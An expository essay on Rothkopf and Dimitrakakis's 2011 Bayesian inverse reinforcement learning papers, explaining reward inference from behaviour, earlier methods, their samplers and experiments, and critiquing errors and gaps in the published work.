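# Christos Dimitrakakis and Constantin Rothkopf on inferring preferences from behaviour

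## Inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour: the problem before 2011

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises the total reward. IRL starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward function. It is useful for studying animals and people, and in engineering, where it is often easier to show a machine how to drive than to write a reward function for good driving.

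In 2011, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* and Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* recast the task as a problem in Bayesian statistics. Christos Dimitrakakis, who works on Bayesian inference and reinforcement learning, contributed the decision theory. Constantin Rothkopf had written his 2008 doctoral thesis at the University of Rochester on models of visually guided behaviour, and he contributed the question of which rewards are implicit in what people do.

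### From gambles to mazes

Preference elicitation is much older than IRL. Economists have long studied how to infer an agent's utility from its answers to queries, according to a footnote in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis describe the goal as determining whether a decision maker prefers some events to others and, if so, by how much. They assume that the decision maker can rank at least some of the events. They also assume the expected utility hypothesis, which holds that each event has a numerical utility and that the decision maker chooses the gamble with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability.

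Gambles make it possible to measure how much a person prefers one outcome to another. Suppose a woman prefers a week by the sea to a week in the mountains, and the mountains to staying at home. Let the sea have a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between the mountains for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the sea and a 30% chance of home, then the mountains have a utility of 0.7. A questioner can find that number by varying the odds until she is indifferent.

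In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the observer asks the agent no questions and has only a record of what it did, in an environment where each choice affects which choices come next. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis contrast this with user modelling, the estimation of customers' tastes, where the options stay the same and the analyst can often decide what to ask.

The usual mathematical model of such surroundings is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function ρ and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

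Picture a mouse in a very small maze: three squares in a row, A, B and C. The squares are the states. The actions are a step left and a step right, and a step into the end wall leaves the mouse where it is. There is food in C, so ρ gives 1 for every moment the mouse spends there and 0 for every moment elsewhere. (Moves in this maze always succeed. The formalism also allows a slippery floor, on which a step sometimes goes astray.) A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each square. The mouse's utility is its discounted total of rewards,

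r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

so that with γ = 0.9 food one step away counts for nine tenths of food now.

The optimal Q-value, Q\*(s, a), is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. A mouse that stays in C for ever collects a discounted reward of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A step right from B earns nothing immediately but takes the mouse to C, so Q\*(B, right) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the mouse steps left to A instead, it needs two more steps to reach C, so Q\*(B, left) = 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. Going left from B is a mistake that reduces the expected discounted reward by 1.71.

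### One behaviour, many goals

An observer who cannot see the food sees only that the mouse always steps right. Food in C explains this, but so does something frightening in A. If ρ is −1 in A and 0 elsewhere, always stepping right is again optimal, because it keeps the mouse away from A. A reward function that is zero everywhere also explains the behaviour, because every policy is then optimal.

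This is the basic difficulty of the field, and every method before 2011 had to do something about it. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described the recovery of an agent's exact reward weights as an ill-posed problem for this reason, and gave the all-zero case as an example. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), drew a process with four states in which a high reward at any one of three of them would account for the same expert's conduct. Longer observation of the same optimal behaviour in the same maze does not help, since the hundredth step to the right fits all the explanations as well as the first did. (Work on identifiability after 2011 asked which kinds of extra data would.)

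### What the earlier methods assumed

Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published the first machine-learning algorithms for it in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the demonstrator, the agent under observation, behaves optimally. For a fixed policy, the value of each state is a linear function of the rewards, so the assumption that no other action would have been better can be written as a list of linear inequalities. Any reward function that satisfies them is a candidate, including one that is zero everywhere. Ng and Russell looked for a candidate under which the demonstrator's action beats the next best by the widest margin, which a linear program can find efficiently. Mario Martin's lecture slides describe the rest of the method, a preference for small rewards and a cap on their size. Without some such limit, scaling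 up all the rewards could increase the margin indefinitely.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis called this approach elegant but had two complaints about it. The first was that the linear program needs a good estimate of the optimal policy, which is hard to get if the demonstrator rarely visits some states. This problem is most serious for the versions of the algorithm that take a complete policy as input, though Ng and Russell also gave a version that uses only a finite set of recorded trajectories. The second complaint was that in some environments the margin does not exist. If two identical tunnels joined every pair of squares in the maze, each good action would have an alternative of exactly equal value, and no choice of rewards could separate them.

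Another approach was to learn a good policy without identifying the true reward function. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) used highway driving as their example. They wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could specify a reward function for driving well. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, ρ(s) = w · φ(s), where φ might record whether the car has just hit another or is in the middle lane, and only the weights w are unknown. The value of a policy π is then w · μ(π), where μ(π) gives the expected discounted total of each feature under that policy. If the learner's totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's, their values differ by at most ε for every weight vector of length at most 1. The algorithm repeatedly chooses weights under which the expert beats all the policies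 found so far, finds the best policy for those weights, and stops when the expert's lead has shrunk to ε. Its guarantee holds even if it never finds the true weights.

Abbeel and Ng say that the expert is trying to optimise a reward "without necessarily succeeding", and that thinking of the expert as optimal is only an aid to the reader. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis are therefore not quite fair when they cite this paper as one that assumes an optimal demonstrator. Its limitation is instead that a learner which matches a poor expert's totals will do about as poorly as the expert.

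Matching feature totals is also ambiguous, because many different mixtures of behaviour produce the same totals. Ziebart and colleagues resolved this with the principle of maximum entropy. Among the probability distributions over paths that match the demonstrated totals, they chose the one with the highest entropy, which adds the fewest further assumptions. When actions have deterministic outcomes, the probability of a path is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so equally good paths are equally likely and better ones are exponentially more likely. The method therefore allows for a demonstrator who does not always choose the best path. They recorded more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, and fitted the model to a fifth of the rest. On the remaining 7,403 trips,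 the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 77.3% for a method that models each turn separately, through its Q-value, and 75.3% for a margin-based method. These figures measure how accurately the methods predict routes, but not whether the learned penalties for turns and side roads match the drivers' own preferences.

The 2011 papers cite a successor, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, which deals properly with chance outcomes that the agent learns of only as it goes along. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis granted that maximum entropy methods have good worst-case guarantees, so that the estimated policy will be close to the agent's. They objected that closeness cuts both ways: the learner is almost certain to do neither much better nor much worse than the demonstrator. This is right about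 a learner that adopts the estimated policy. It is less clearly right about one that takes the estimated reward and optimises it. The 2010 paper did exactly that with a simulated helicopter, using five deliberately flawed demonstrations of hovering, and the resulting controller was never worse than the demonstrations under the true cost function and often better. (The guarantee of "never worse" depends on the cost being quadratic.)

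Umar Syed and Robert Schapire had already criticised Abbeel and Ng's approach for mimicking the expert. In their *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2008), the learner plays a game against an imaginary opponent. The learner picks a policy, or a random mixture of policies, and the opponent picks the feature weights under which the learner does worst relative to the expert. The weights must be non-negative, which assumes that someone has correctly labelled each feature as good or bad. The learner can always at least draw, so it never does worse than the expert, apart from estimation error. If some policy collects more of every good feature than the expert does, the learner wins and does better than the expert whatever the true weights are. The algorithm, MWAL (multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning), solves the game by repeatedly shifting weight towards the features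 on which the learner is doing badly.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis wrote that MWAL was the only method they knew of that limits how much worse than the demonstrator the learner can be without also limiting how much better. They said they knew of no sufficient conditions for a significant improvement. Syed and Schapire had given one, a positive value of the game, but it is hard to meet. If the features in the maze are the time spent in each square, they add up to a fixed total, so more time in C means less in A or B, and no policy can beat the expert on all three. The learner's best play is then to match the expert's time in each square. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis used features of this kind when they tested MWAL.

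### Keeping every explanation, with a probability

The remaining response to the ambiguity was to accept it, and to report a probability for each reward function in place of a single answer. Bayes' rule does the bookkeeping:

P(ρ | data) = P(data | ρ) × P(ρ) / P(data).

The prior P(ρ) is how plausible a reward function ρ was before anyone watched the agent. The likelihood P(data | ρ) is how probable the observed actions would be if ρ were the agent's reward function. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one gives the posterior.

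To compute a likelihood one needs a model of how the demonstrator chooses, mistakes included. A common one is the softmax policy, also known as Boltzmann-rational choice:

π(a | s) = exp(c Q\*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(c Q\*(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all the actions b available in state s. The number c, the inverse temperature, expresses how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. At c = 0 it chooses at random, and for very large c it is practically optimal. With food in C and c = 1, the mouse in B steps right about 85% of the time.

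Suppose the observer knows that c = 1 and initially thinks three reward functions equally likely: food in C, food in A, or nothing anywhere. After the mouse takes one step right from B, their probabilities are roughly 56%, 10% and 33%. If it steps right on all of ten visits to B, the probability of food in C rises above 99%. The zero reward function becomes improbable because an indifferent mouse would be unlikely to step right every time. No behaviour could rule that function out if the demonstrator were assumed to be perfect. Some ambiguity remains, because adding the same constant to the reward of every square leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling the rewards while halving c.

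Ramachandran and Amir applied Bayesian inference to inverse reinforcement learning in 2007 and named preference elicitation as one of its uses. They assumed that the expert tries to maximise reward, rather than, for instance, making random moves to explore, and that its policy does not change over time. The expert could still make mistakes, and its policy did not have to be fully known. They showed that when the expert is optimal and its whole policy is known, Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, which expects most rewards to be close to zero. They also proved that a learner uncertain about the reward function minimises its expected loss by following the policy that is optimal for the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

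Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis regarded their framework as a generalisation of Ramachandran and Amir's, which made the posterior proportional to the prior times exp(c Σ Q\*(s, a)), summed over the observed steps. They called this exponential likelihood an ad hoc choice and probably the weakest point of the approach. Ramachandran and Amir had suggested that a maximum entropy argument might justify it, but Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis replied in 2011 that the actual maximum entropy method does not use the value function in that way.

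In the maze, adding 1 to the reward of every square raises every Q-value by 10 and leaves the mouse's behaviour unchanged. Yet each observed step now multiplies the weight of the new reward function by exp(10c), as if the step were evidence for it. In a softmax policy, the sum in the denominator cancels this factor. When Ziebart and colleagues compared methods in 2008, they read the 2007 model as if it contained that denominator. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis added the missing part to the model itself, with a prior over reward functions and, for each reward function, a separate prior over the policies that an agent with those rewards might follow.

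## The first 2011 paper: inferring rewards and policy together

*Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* appeared in September 2011 in the proceedings of ECML PKDD, a European machine-learning conference. In it, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis described an observer who is unsure what an agent wants and how well the agent pursues it, and who learns about both together.

### The model

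The model's two priors are P(ρ), over reward functions, and P(π | ρ), over the policies of an agent whose reward function is ρ. An observer who expects agents to be nearly optimal will put most of the weight of P(π | ρ) on policies that earn almost as much reward as the best one. The agent's policy produces the actions, and the environment produces the next states. The observer sees the states and actions but not the rewards.

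In the simplest version, the observer also knows the discount factor γ and the probability of each next state after each action. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis noted that further priors could cover these too, and they reported promising preliminary results for estimating γ. An unknown environment is harder, because computing the best policy is difficult without knowing what the actions do. Tossou and Dimitrakakis later addressed that case with simplified models in *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments* (2014). The agent's utility also doesn't have to be a discounted sum. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis suggested, for example, an agent that collects gold coins in a maze with traps, and whose utility is the logarithm of the number of coins if it gets out and zero if it does not.

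Their Lemma 1 gives the posterior for any choice of the two priors, provided that the agent's choice of action depends only on its present state:

P(ρ | data) ∝ P(ρ) × ∫ π(a₁ | s₁) π(a₂ | s₂) … π(a_T | s_T) dP(π | ρ).

The observer scores a reward function by calculating how probable the recorded actions are under each policy that an agent with those rewards might follow, then averaging these probabilities.

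The formula contains no transition probabilities, although the recorded states depend on them, because they cancel. Under a policy π, the probability of the whole record is the product of the action probabilities π(a_t | s_t) and the transition probabilities τ(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}). The transition probabilities do not depend on the mouse's rewards or policy, so they come out of the integral and cancel between the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule. For example, suppose that the mouse in the three-square maze steps right from B, but a slippery floor carries it to A. The chance of this slip is the same whatever the mouse wants and whatever its policy is, so the slip is no evidence about its goals. The observer still has to know how slippery the floor is, because the value of each action depends on where it is likely to lead.

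Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis specified P(π | ρ) by assuming that the agent follows a softmax policy, a form they later called awkward and hard to justify in their second paper. Together, ρ and the inverse temperature c determine the softmax policy, so a prior on c serves as the prior on policies. In the experiments they used a Gamma(1,1) prior, which has density e^(−c) and mean 1.

Uncertainty about c weakens the evidence in each action, because the mouse might have a low c, in which case its actions are little evidence of where the food is. With the Gamma(1,1) prior on c, a single step right from B raises the probability of food in C to 51% and leaves the probability of food in A at 16%. If c is known to be 1, these probabilities are 56% and 10%.

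### Sampling the posterior

The posterior has no simple formula, because the scaling constant in Bayes' rule is an integral over every possible reward function. The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard tool of Bayesian statistics, avoids computing it. The algorithm moves from one candidate explanation to another in such a way that, in the long run, it spends time at each in proportion to its posterior probability. The list of explanations it has visited then serves as a sample from the posterior. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's version repeats five steps:

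1. Draw a new reward function from its prior.
2. Draw a new value of c from the Gamma prior.
3. Compute the optimal Q-values for this reward function, and from them the softmax policy.
4. Compute L, the probability of the recorded actions under that policy.
5. Compare the new explanation with the current one, and either move to it or stay, adding the current explanation to the list again.

The third step is the expensive one, since every proposal means solving a complete planning problem.

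The rule for the last step follows from the general form of the algorithm. Let f be the target, here the posterior, and g the distribution that supplies the proposals. The algorithm accepts a new candidate with probability

min{1, [f(new) / g(new)] / [f(old) / g(old)]}.

The posterior is proportional to L times the prior. Since the proposals come from the prior, g is the prior and cancels within each bracket, leaving only L(new) / L(old). The sampler should therefore always accept an explanation that makes the recorded actions more probable than the current one does. If an explanation makes them half as probable, the sampler should accept it half the time.

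Line 5 of the published algorithm instead sets the score of a proposal to L divided by the prior densities of ρ and c. This division accounts for g but leaves out the matching prior factor in f. It appears in both the June 2011 preprint and the printed chapter, in the proceedings edited by Gunopulos, Hofmann and colleagues (2011). In the anonymous version that Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis submitted to the conference, line 5 correctly uses the likelihood alone, so the division was probably introduced during revision. (The submission had a different error on the next line, "max" in place of "min", which would make the sampler accept every proposal.) The second paper's basic algorithm also weights its samples by the likelihood alone. The error may therefore be only in the pseudocode, but the publications do not show which rule the experiments used.

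A sampler that followed the printed line would lose the prior, because drawing proposals in proportion to the prior and then dividing by it gives a distribution proportional to L. In the experiments this would have made no difference for the rewards, whose prior was uniform, but it would have for c. Dividing by e^(−c) multiplies the score by e^c, which would give all values of c from zero to infinity equal prior weight. Under a reward function that makes every recorded action the best one available, L approaches 1 as c grows, so the total weight is infinite and the sampler has no distribution to converge to.

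### What the data leave open

A small example shows how much the prior on c can matter. An agent with one state and two actions has chosen the first action 8 times out of 10. Both actions lead back to the same state, so their Q-values differ only by the gap between their immediate rewards. For a softmax agent, the odds of the first action are exp(c × gap) to 1. The data fit best when those odds are 4 to 1, so c × gap is ln 4, or about 1.39.

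The ten choices determine only the product of the two factors, not each factor separately. The agent could have a mild preference that it acts on reliably (a gap of 0.2 with c = 6.9) or a strong preference that it acts on carelessly (a gap of 0.8 with c = 1.7), and both fit the choices equally well. A thousand more choices in the same proportion would only determine the product more precisely.

Which preference is more probable therefore depends on the priors. The Gamma(1,1) density is about 180 times as high at 1.7 as at 6.9, which favours the strong preference. The prior on rewards favours the mild preference, but by less, because two numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 are four times as likely to differ by about 0.2 as by about 0.8. Together the priors favour the strong preference by about 45 to 1. With line 5 as printed, the factor of 180 disappears and the mild preference is favoured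 by 4 to 1.

In the second paper, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf adopted a prior under which the rewards of all the states add up to one, and wrote that it clearly separates the reward function from c. This prior rules out doubling every reward, but some ambiguity remains. Averaging any such reward function with one that has the same total but gives every state an equal reward keeps the sum at one and halves every difference between states. An agent with the averaged rewards and twice the c behaves exactly as before.

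The difference between the two explanations doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know what to do, because the first action is better under both. This is a large part of why the method could do well in the experiments.

### The Gibbs sampler

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis also gave a second version of the model, which includes the rewards the agent received along the way. In this version, ρ gives a probability distribution over rewards for each state and action, and the observer also tries to reconstruct the hidden sequence of rewards. That could be useful for studying the sequence itself, for instance in an experiment on what a subject found rewarding and when.

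The sampler for this model combines Gibbs sampling, which updates each unknown in turn while holding the others fixed, with the Metropolis-Hastings step used before. The algorithm starts with a simulated sequence of rewards and draws a reward function from the prior updated on that sequence. It then draws c, builds the softmax policy, and accepts or rejects the proposal. Finally, it simulates a new sequence of rewards from the current reward function and repeats the process.

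The updating is easy if the prior has a suitable form. In the experiments, each reward was either 0 or 1, and the unknown probability of a 1 had a uniform prior, which is the same as Beta(1,1). If an imagined sequence contains seven 1s and three 0s for some state, the computer just adds those counts to the prior's parameters to get Beta(8,4). Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis acknowledged that this requires a strong assumption about the distribution that the rewards come from.

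The basic sampler proposes each reward function from scratch. With a long demonstration, almost every proposal fits far worse than the best one found so far, so the sampler stays where it is. In the extreme case, it moves only when a proposal beats all the earlier ones, which happens about ten times in 10,000 proposals. The hybrid sampler draws imagined rewards from the current reward function, so its proposals are close to that function. After 100 imagined rewards for a state, a typical proposal changes that state's reward probability by less than 0.1. These proposals are more likely to fit, but the sampler takes a long time to reach a very different reward function.

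### The experiments

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested both samplers on simulated agents in random decision processes and in grid mazes with randomly placed walls. In the random decision processes, the agent had four actions. Each action led to its own set of states, a quarter of the total, with randomly chosen probabilities, and these sets could overlap. In the mazes, an action succeeded with probability 0.7 and otherwise moved the agent to a random neighbouring square. The demonstrator always followed a softmax policy. For each setting, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis generated 100 environments and gave every method the same demonstration in each. They ran each sampler for 10,000 samples and discarded the first 2,000 to let the process settle.

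They compared the samplers with three earlier methods, which they implemented themselves. The first was Ng and Russell's linear program, for which they estimated the agent's policy from the demonstration. The second, Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method Policy Walk, started from the linear program's solution, as Ramachandran had advised in correspondence, and improved on it consistently but only slightly. Other starting points generally gave worse results. The third was Syed and Schapire's game-theoretic algorithm, MWAL.

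Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf measured the loss of each method's policy under the demonstrator's true reward function. The loss was the value of the optimal policy minus the value of the learned one, summed over all states. The learned policies were greedy, so they always took the action that looked best under the estimated rewards. Policies that were not greedy generally did worse.

The basic sampler had a lower loss than the demonstrator in every setting, even when the demonstrator was nearly optimal. The Gibbs sampler's loss was generally between those of the basic sampler and the demonstrator, though it sometimes failed to beat the demonstrator. On average, the earlier methods did not improve on the demonstrator, and in many cases they were significantly worse. MWAL was the most robust of them and stayed close to the demonstrator's performance but never exceeded it.

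In further tests on the random decision processes, both samplers improved significantly as the demonstration grew from 10 steps to 5,000, while the earlier methods gained less. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis concluded that a poor estimate of the demonstrator's policy could not explain the earlier methods' results. The methods' ranking also stayed the same as the number of states rose from 10 to 200.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tentatively suggested that the linear program may suffer from its assumption that the demonstrator is optimal, Policy Walk from a very restrictive prior, and MWAL from being too conservative, since it optimises for the worst case. They attributed the Gibbs sampler's inconsistency to the need to estimate the rewards received as well. But unobserved rewards contain no information about ρ, so with the same priors the two models have the same posterior over reward functions.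 If the samplers lead to different policies, at least one of them had probably not converged, although they judged 10,000 samples to be enough for both.

### How a learner can beat its demonstrator

An observer can learn from an agent how to do better than the agent itself, as the mouse example shows. With food in C and c = 1, the mouse goes the wrong way about 15% of the time in B and about 30% of the time in the other two squares. Its loss, summed over the three squares, is about 7.8, while the values of the optimal policy sum to 27.1. An observer who infers from the overall direction of the mouse's movements that there is food in C can step right every time and have no loss.

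So the greedy policy improves on the demonstrator by removing random errors, the only kind the demonstrators made in these experiments. A much simpler learner, which copied the demonstrator's most frequent action in each state, would remove many of them too. After ten visits to B, it would choose correctly there about 99% of the time without inferring what the mouse wanted. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis did not include such a learner, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from inferring preferences. The inferred reward function should help most in states that the demonstrator rarely or never visited, where there is little or nothing to copy.

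People and animals also make systematic mistakes. Suppose the mouse wrongly remembers that the food is in A and goes left almost every time. The softmax model can't represent a false memory, so the observer will conclude that A is rewarding, and the greedy policy will make the mistake even more often than the mouse did.

The simulations also suited the samplers in other ways. The demonstrators chose their actions by the same softmax rule that the samplers assumed, and the true reward functions came from a product of Beta distributions, the same family as the samplers' prior. Neither the linear program nor MWAL was matched to the simulations in this way. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis claimed only that their samplers beat the alternatives for one particular choice of prior on policies.

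The prior on c, by contrast, fitted badly. The demonstrators' inverse temperatures ran from 1 to 21, but a Gamma(1,1) distribution gives a value above 21 less than once in a billion draws, and the largest of 10,000 draws is typically about 10. The sampler therefore could not have found the true c for the most reliable demonstrators, and would have had to overestimate the differences between rewards to compensate. It still found good policies, which counts in its favour as a method for that purpose.

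It also shows why the loss is weak evidence for another claim in the abstract, that "preferences can be determined accurately". Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis measured how well the learned policies performed, but did not report how far the estimated rewards were from the true ones. A policy can perform well even when the estimated rewards are wrong. In the maze, the true reward is 1 in C and 0 in A and B. An observer who estimated 0.6 in C, 0.5 in B and 0 in A would be badly wrong about how much the mouse likes B, but would still always step right, with a loss of zero. The error could matter if someone then moved a wall or closed off C.

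The loss gives every state equal weight, however often an agent would visit it, and the conference's anonymous reviewers pointed out that another weighting might rank the methods differently. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis conceded the general point in a footnote. They had considered weighting states by how often the optimal policy visits them, but found this problematic in environments where parts of the state space can become unreachable. They added that they had looked carefully at the results and determined that the basic sampler's policies were "strictly dominating". If this means that those policies were better in every state, it answers the objection, since no weighting could then change the ranking. But the published results are totals over all the states, so readers can't use them to check this.

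## The second 2011 paper: several tasks or several demonstrators

The first paper assumed that all recorded behaviour came from one agent with one reward function, but real records are often mixed. Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, describe people sorting onions on a farm's processing line. Sometimes the sorters picked up an onion and inspected it, and sometimes they just rolled the onions to see more of each one, which was quicker but less accurate. A single reward function would explain neither technique well.

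In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, presented at the European Workshop on Reinforcement Learning in 2011, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf gave every demonstration its own reward function and policy. The demonstrations may come from one agent with different goals on different occasions, or from several agents that approach the same problem with different preferences. The mathematics is the same in both cases, and they use "task" for both. They intended the method for experiments on what motivates human and animal subjects, and for learning from several teachers.

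### Sharing evidence without merging the agents

An observer could analyse each demonstration separately, but a short demonstration contains little evidence. Pooling all the demonstrations gives more evidence, but about a mixture of different rewards. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) write in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* that fitting one reward to a mixed pool "produces an average that represents nobody".

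A hierarchical prior is a compromise between the two. The observer assumes that the agents' reward functions all come from one population, but doesn't know what the population is like, so puts a prior on that too (a "hyperprior"). Each demonstration is evidence about one agent and, through that agent, about the population. The observer then uses what it learns about the population as the starting point for inferring every other agent's reward function.

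Suppose ten mice take turns in the three-square maze. Each likes either food in C or food in A, and the observer initially considers every proportion of the two types equally likely. Nine mice clearly prefer C. Before the tenth mouse moves, the observer gives it a 91% chance of preferring C too. If it then steps left from B, this falls to 64% (with c = 1, as before), and if it steps left again on a second visit to B, to 25%. An observer who had never seen the other mice would give it a 15% chance of preferring C after the first step. An observer who assumed a single reward function for all ten would continue to believe that they preferred C until the tenth mouse's steps outweighed those of the other nine combined.

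The model also learns how much the agents have in common. If five of the first nine mice had preferred C and four A, the observer would start with a 55% probability that the tenth prefers C, having learned almost nothing about it from the others.

### The multitask reward-prior model

The first of the paper's two models extends the earlier paper's single-task model. Each agent m has a reward function ρ_m and an inverse temperature c_m, and follows the softmax policy they determine. The inverse temperatures come from a Gamma distribution whose parameters are unknown, so the observer also learns how reliable the agents generally are.

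Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf used a Dirichlet distribution, with one parameter per state, for the rewards, which must add up to one. The relative sizes of the parameters give the average reward in each state, and their total controls how closely individual agents keep to the average. In the maze, the parameters (1, 1, 8) and (10, 10, 80) both give average rewards of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. An agent's reward for C typically differs from 0.8 by about 0.12 with the first set and about 0.04 with the second. A prior on these parameters is therefore a prior on both what the agents tend to want and how much they differ.

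The simplest algorithm draws many guesses about the population from the hyperprior. For each guess, it draws a reward function and an inverse temperature for every task, then computes the probability of each demonstration under the resulting policy. It multiplies these probabilities and uses the rescaled product as the weight of the whole guess. It estimates each task's reward function as the weighted average of the reward functions drawn for that task.

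The multiplication is a serious weakness when there are many tasks, because a guess gets a high weight only if it fits all the demonstrations. If one guess in ten fits any given demonstration well, only one in 10²⁰ will fit twenty. The paper offers Metropolis-Hastings and Gibbs samplers as alternatives.

### The policy-optimality model

The second model doesn't use the softmax rule, which Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf had come to find awkward. They thought it more natural to state a prior on how good the demonstrator is. For example, most people would find it easier to say roughly how far a taxi driver's routes are from the best ones than to give the driver's inverse temperature.

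The model reverses the order of inference. The observer starts with a prior over policies and updates it on the recorded actions, without considering rewards. If the mouse has stepped right on eight of ten visits to B, the probable policies are those under which it steps right there roughly three quarters of the time. The observer then works out which reward functions would make each probable policy a good one.

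A policy π is ε-optimal for a reward function ρ if its value in every state is within ε of the best achievable under ρ. The observer chooses a prior on ε. For a given policy and ε, the reward functions under which the policy is ε-optimal keep their prior weights, rescaled to sum to one, and all others get zero. The observer then averages over ε, and then over the probable policies, to get the posterior.

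Suppose three reward functions have equal prior weights, and the inferred policy loses 0 under the first, 0.5 under the second and 2 under the third. Suppose also that the prior on ε is exponential with rate 1, so the probability that ε exceeds x is e^(−x).

| Value of ε | Prior probability | Reward functions that qualify | Weight each receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 0.393 | first | 0.393 |
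| 0.5 to 2 | 0.471 | first and second | 0.236 |
| above 2 | 0.135 | all three | 0.045 |

The first reward function receives weight from every row and ends up with 0.393 + 0.236 + 0.045, or about 0.67. The second gets about 0.28 and the third about 0.05. The third survives because the observer allows a 13.5% chance that the demonstrator is bad enough to lose 2. (A simpler version of this model followed in 2013.)

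Unlike the softmax model, this model can never rule out a constant reward function, because every policy then has a loss of zero. Suppose the mouse always steps right and the candidates are food in C, food in A and no food. Food in A is practically ruled out, since the mouse would be losing up to 9. But food in C and no food both give a loss of zero, so each ends up with a probability of about one half, however long the observer watches. This drawback doesn't matter to someone who only wants a good policy, but it does matter to a psychologist who wants to know whether the mouse cares about food.

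### How many policies to sample

In practice, the algorithm draws K policies from the posterior and computes the loss of each under every reward function. Theorem 1 limits the error that comes from using K samples in place of the whole posterior. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected error in the value function, in whichever state it is largest, is at most

(2 + ½√(ln K)) / ((1 − γ)√K).

With γ = 0.95 and K = 10,000, the bound is about 0.70, where values can reach 20. With a hundred samples it is about 6.1, nearly a third of that maximum, and with a million it is 0.08.

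The published proof has a small gap. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent samples is likely to be from its expected value. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf apply the inequality to one state at a time but then claim the result for the worst state, which requires an allowance for the number of states. In a problem with five states, the standard correction raises the bound from 0.70 to about 0.75, so the theorem's practical conclusion still holds.

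The theorem covers only finite sets of reward functions. For an infinite set, the paper's algorithm first draws a finite number of reward functions from a prior, and the theorem doesn't account for the error this adds. It also doesn't show whether the inferred preferences are the demonstrator's real ones, since it compares the estimate only with the model's exact posterior.

### The experiments

Some of the experiments used the "chain", a standard test problem, here with five states in a row. The demonstrator was a reinforcement learning program that was still learning the task and took a random action 1% of the time to explore. It was therefore not a softmax agent, which makes this a fairer test than the first paper's simulations.

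The chain experiments also included an imitator for comparison, which the first paper lacked. With single demonstrations of 1,000 and 10,000 steps, the imitator had enough data to do rather well, but the policy-optimality model was consistently better. The reward-prior model, with its simple sampler, converged slowly. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf explained that the policy-optimality model samples policies directly from a posterior that long demonstrations have already narrowed. The reward-prior model's sampler still draws from the prior, and few of those samples fit a long demonstration. Each sample takes more computation in the policy-optimality model, by a constant factor.

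Next they divided ten demonstrations among 1, 2, 5 or 10 tasks, with rewards drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. The multitask reward-prior model's advantage over the imitator grew with the number of tasks. This is weaker evidence for the hierarchical prior than it seems, because with ten tasks the imitator has only one demonstration of each and would do worse even if the multitask model gained nothing from sharing information across tasks. It would have been better to compare the multitask model with the single-task Bayesian method, applied to each task separately.

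The last experiment used random decision processes like those in the first paper. A softmax agent gave one 50-step demonstration of each of 20 tasks, and the results are averages over 100 runs. The first paper's sampler, which assumed that all the demonstrators shared one reward function, found policies that outperformed theirs. The multitask model did clearly better still. As the number of tasks rose from 20 to 60, the multitask model improved further, while the model with one shared reward function slowly got worse.

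The evidence for sharing information across tasks is good here, because each task still had just one demonstration of the same length, so the improvement must have come from the other tasks. But the simulation suited the model, because the reward functions came from a common Dirichlet distribution. They were probably also quite similar, because otherwise a single reward function could hardly have beaten 20 different demonstrators. The experiments with several tasks all used the reward-prior model, so the policy-optimality model, which the paper presents as the more natural one, was never tested on several tasks.

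### Later methods for several reward functions

In *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Habryka (2018) credited the 2011 paper with "a solid theoretical basis" but objected that its inference problem is intractable even for moderately sized decision processes. Each guess now requires one round of planning per task, and the number of guesses needed grows quickly.

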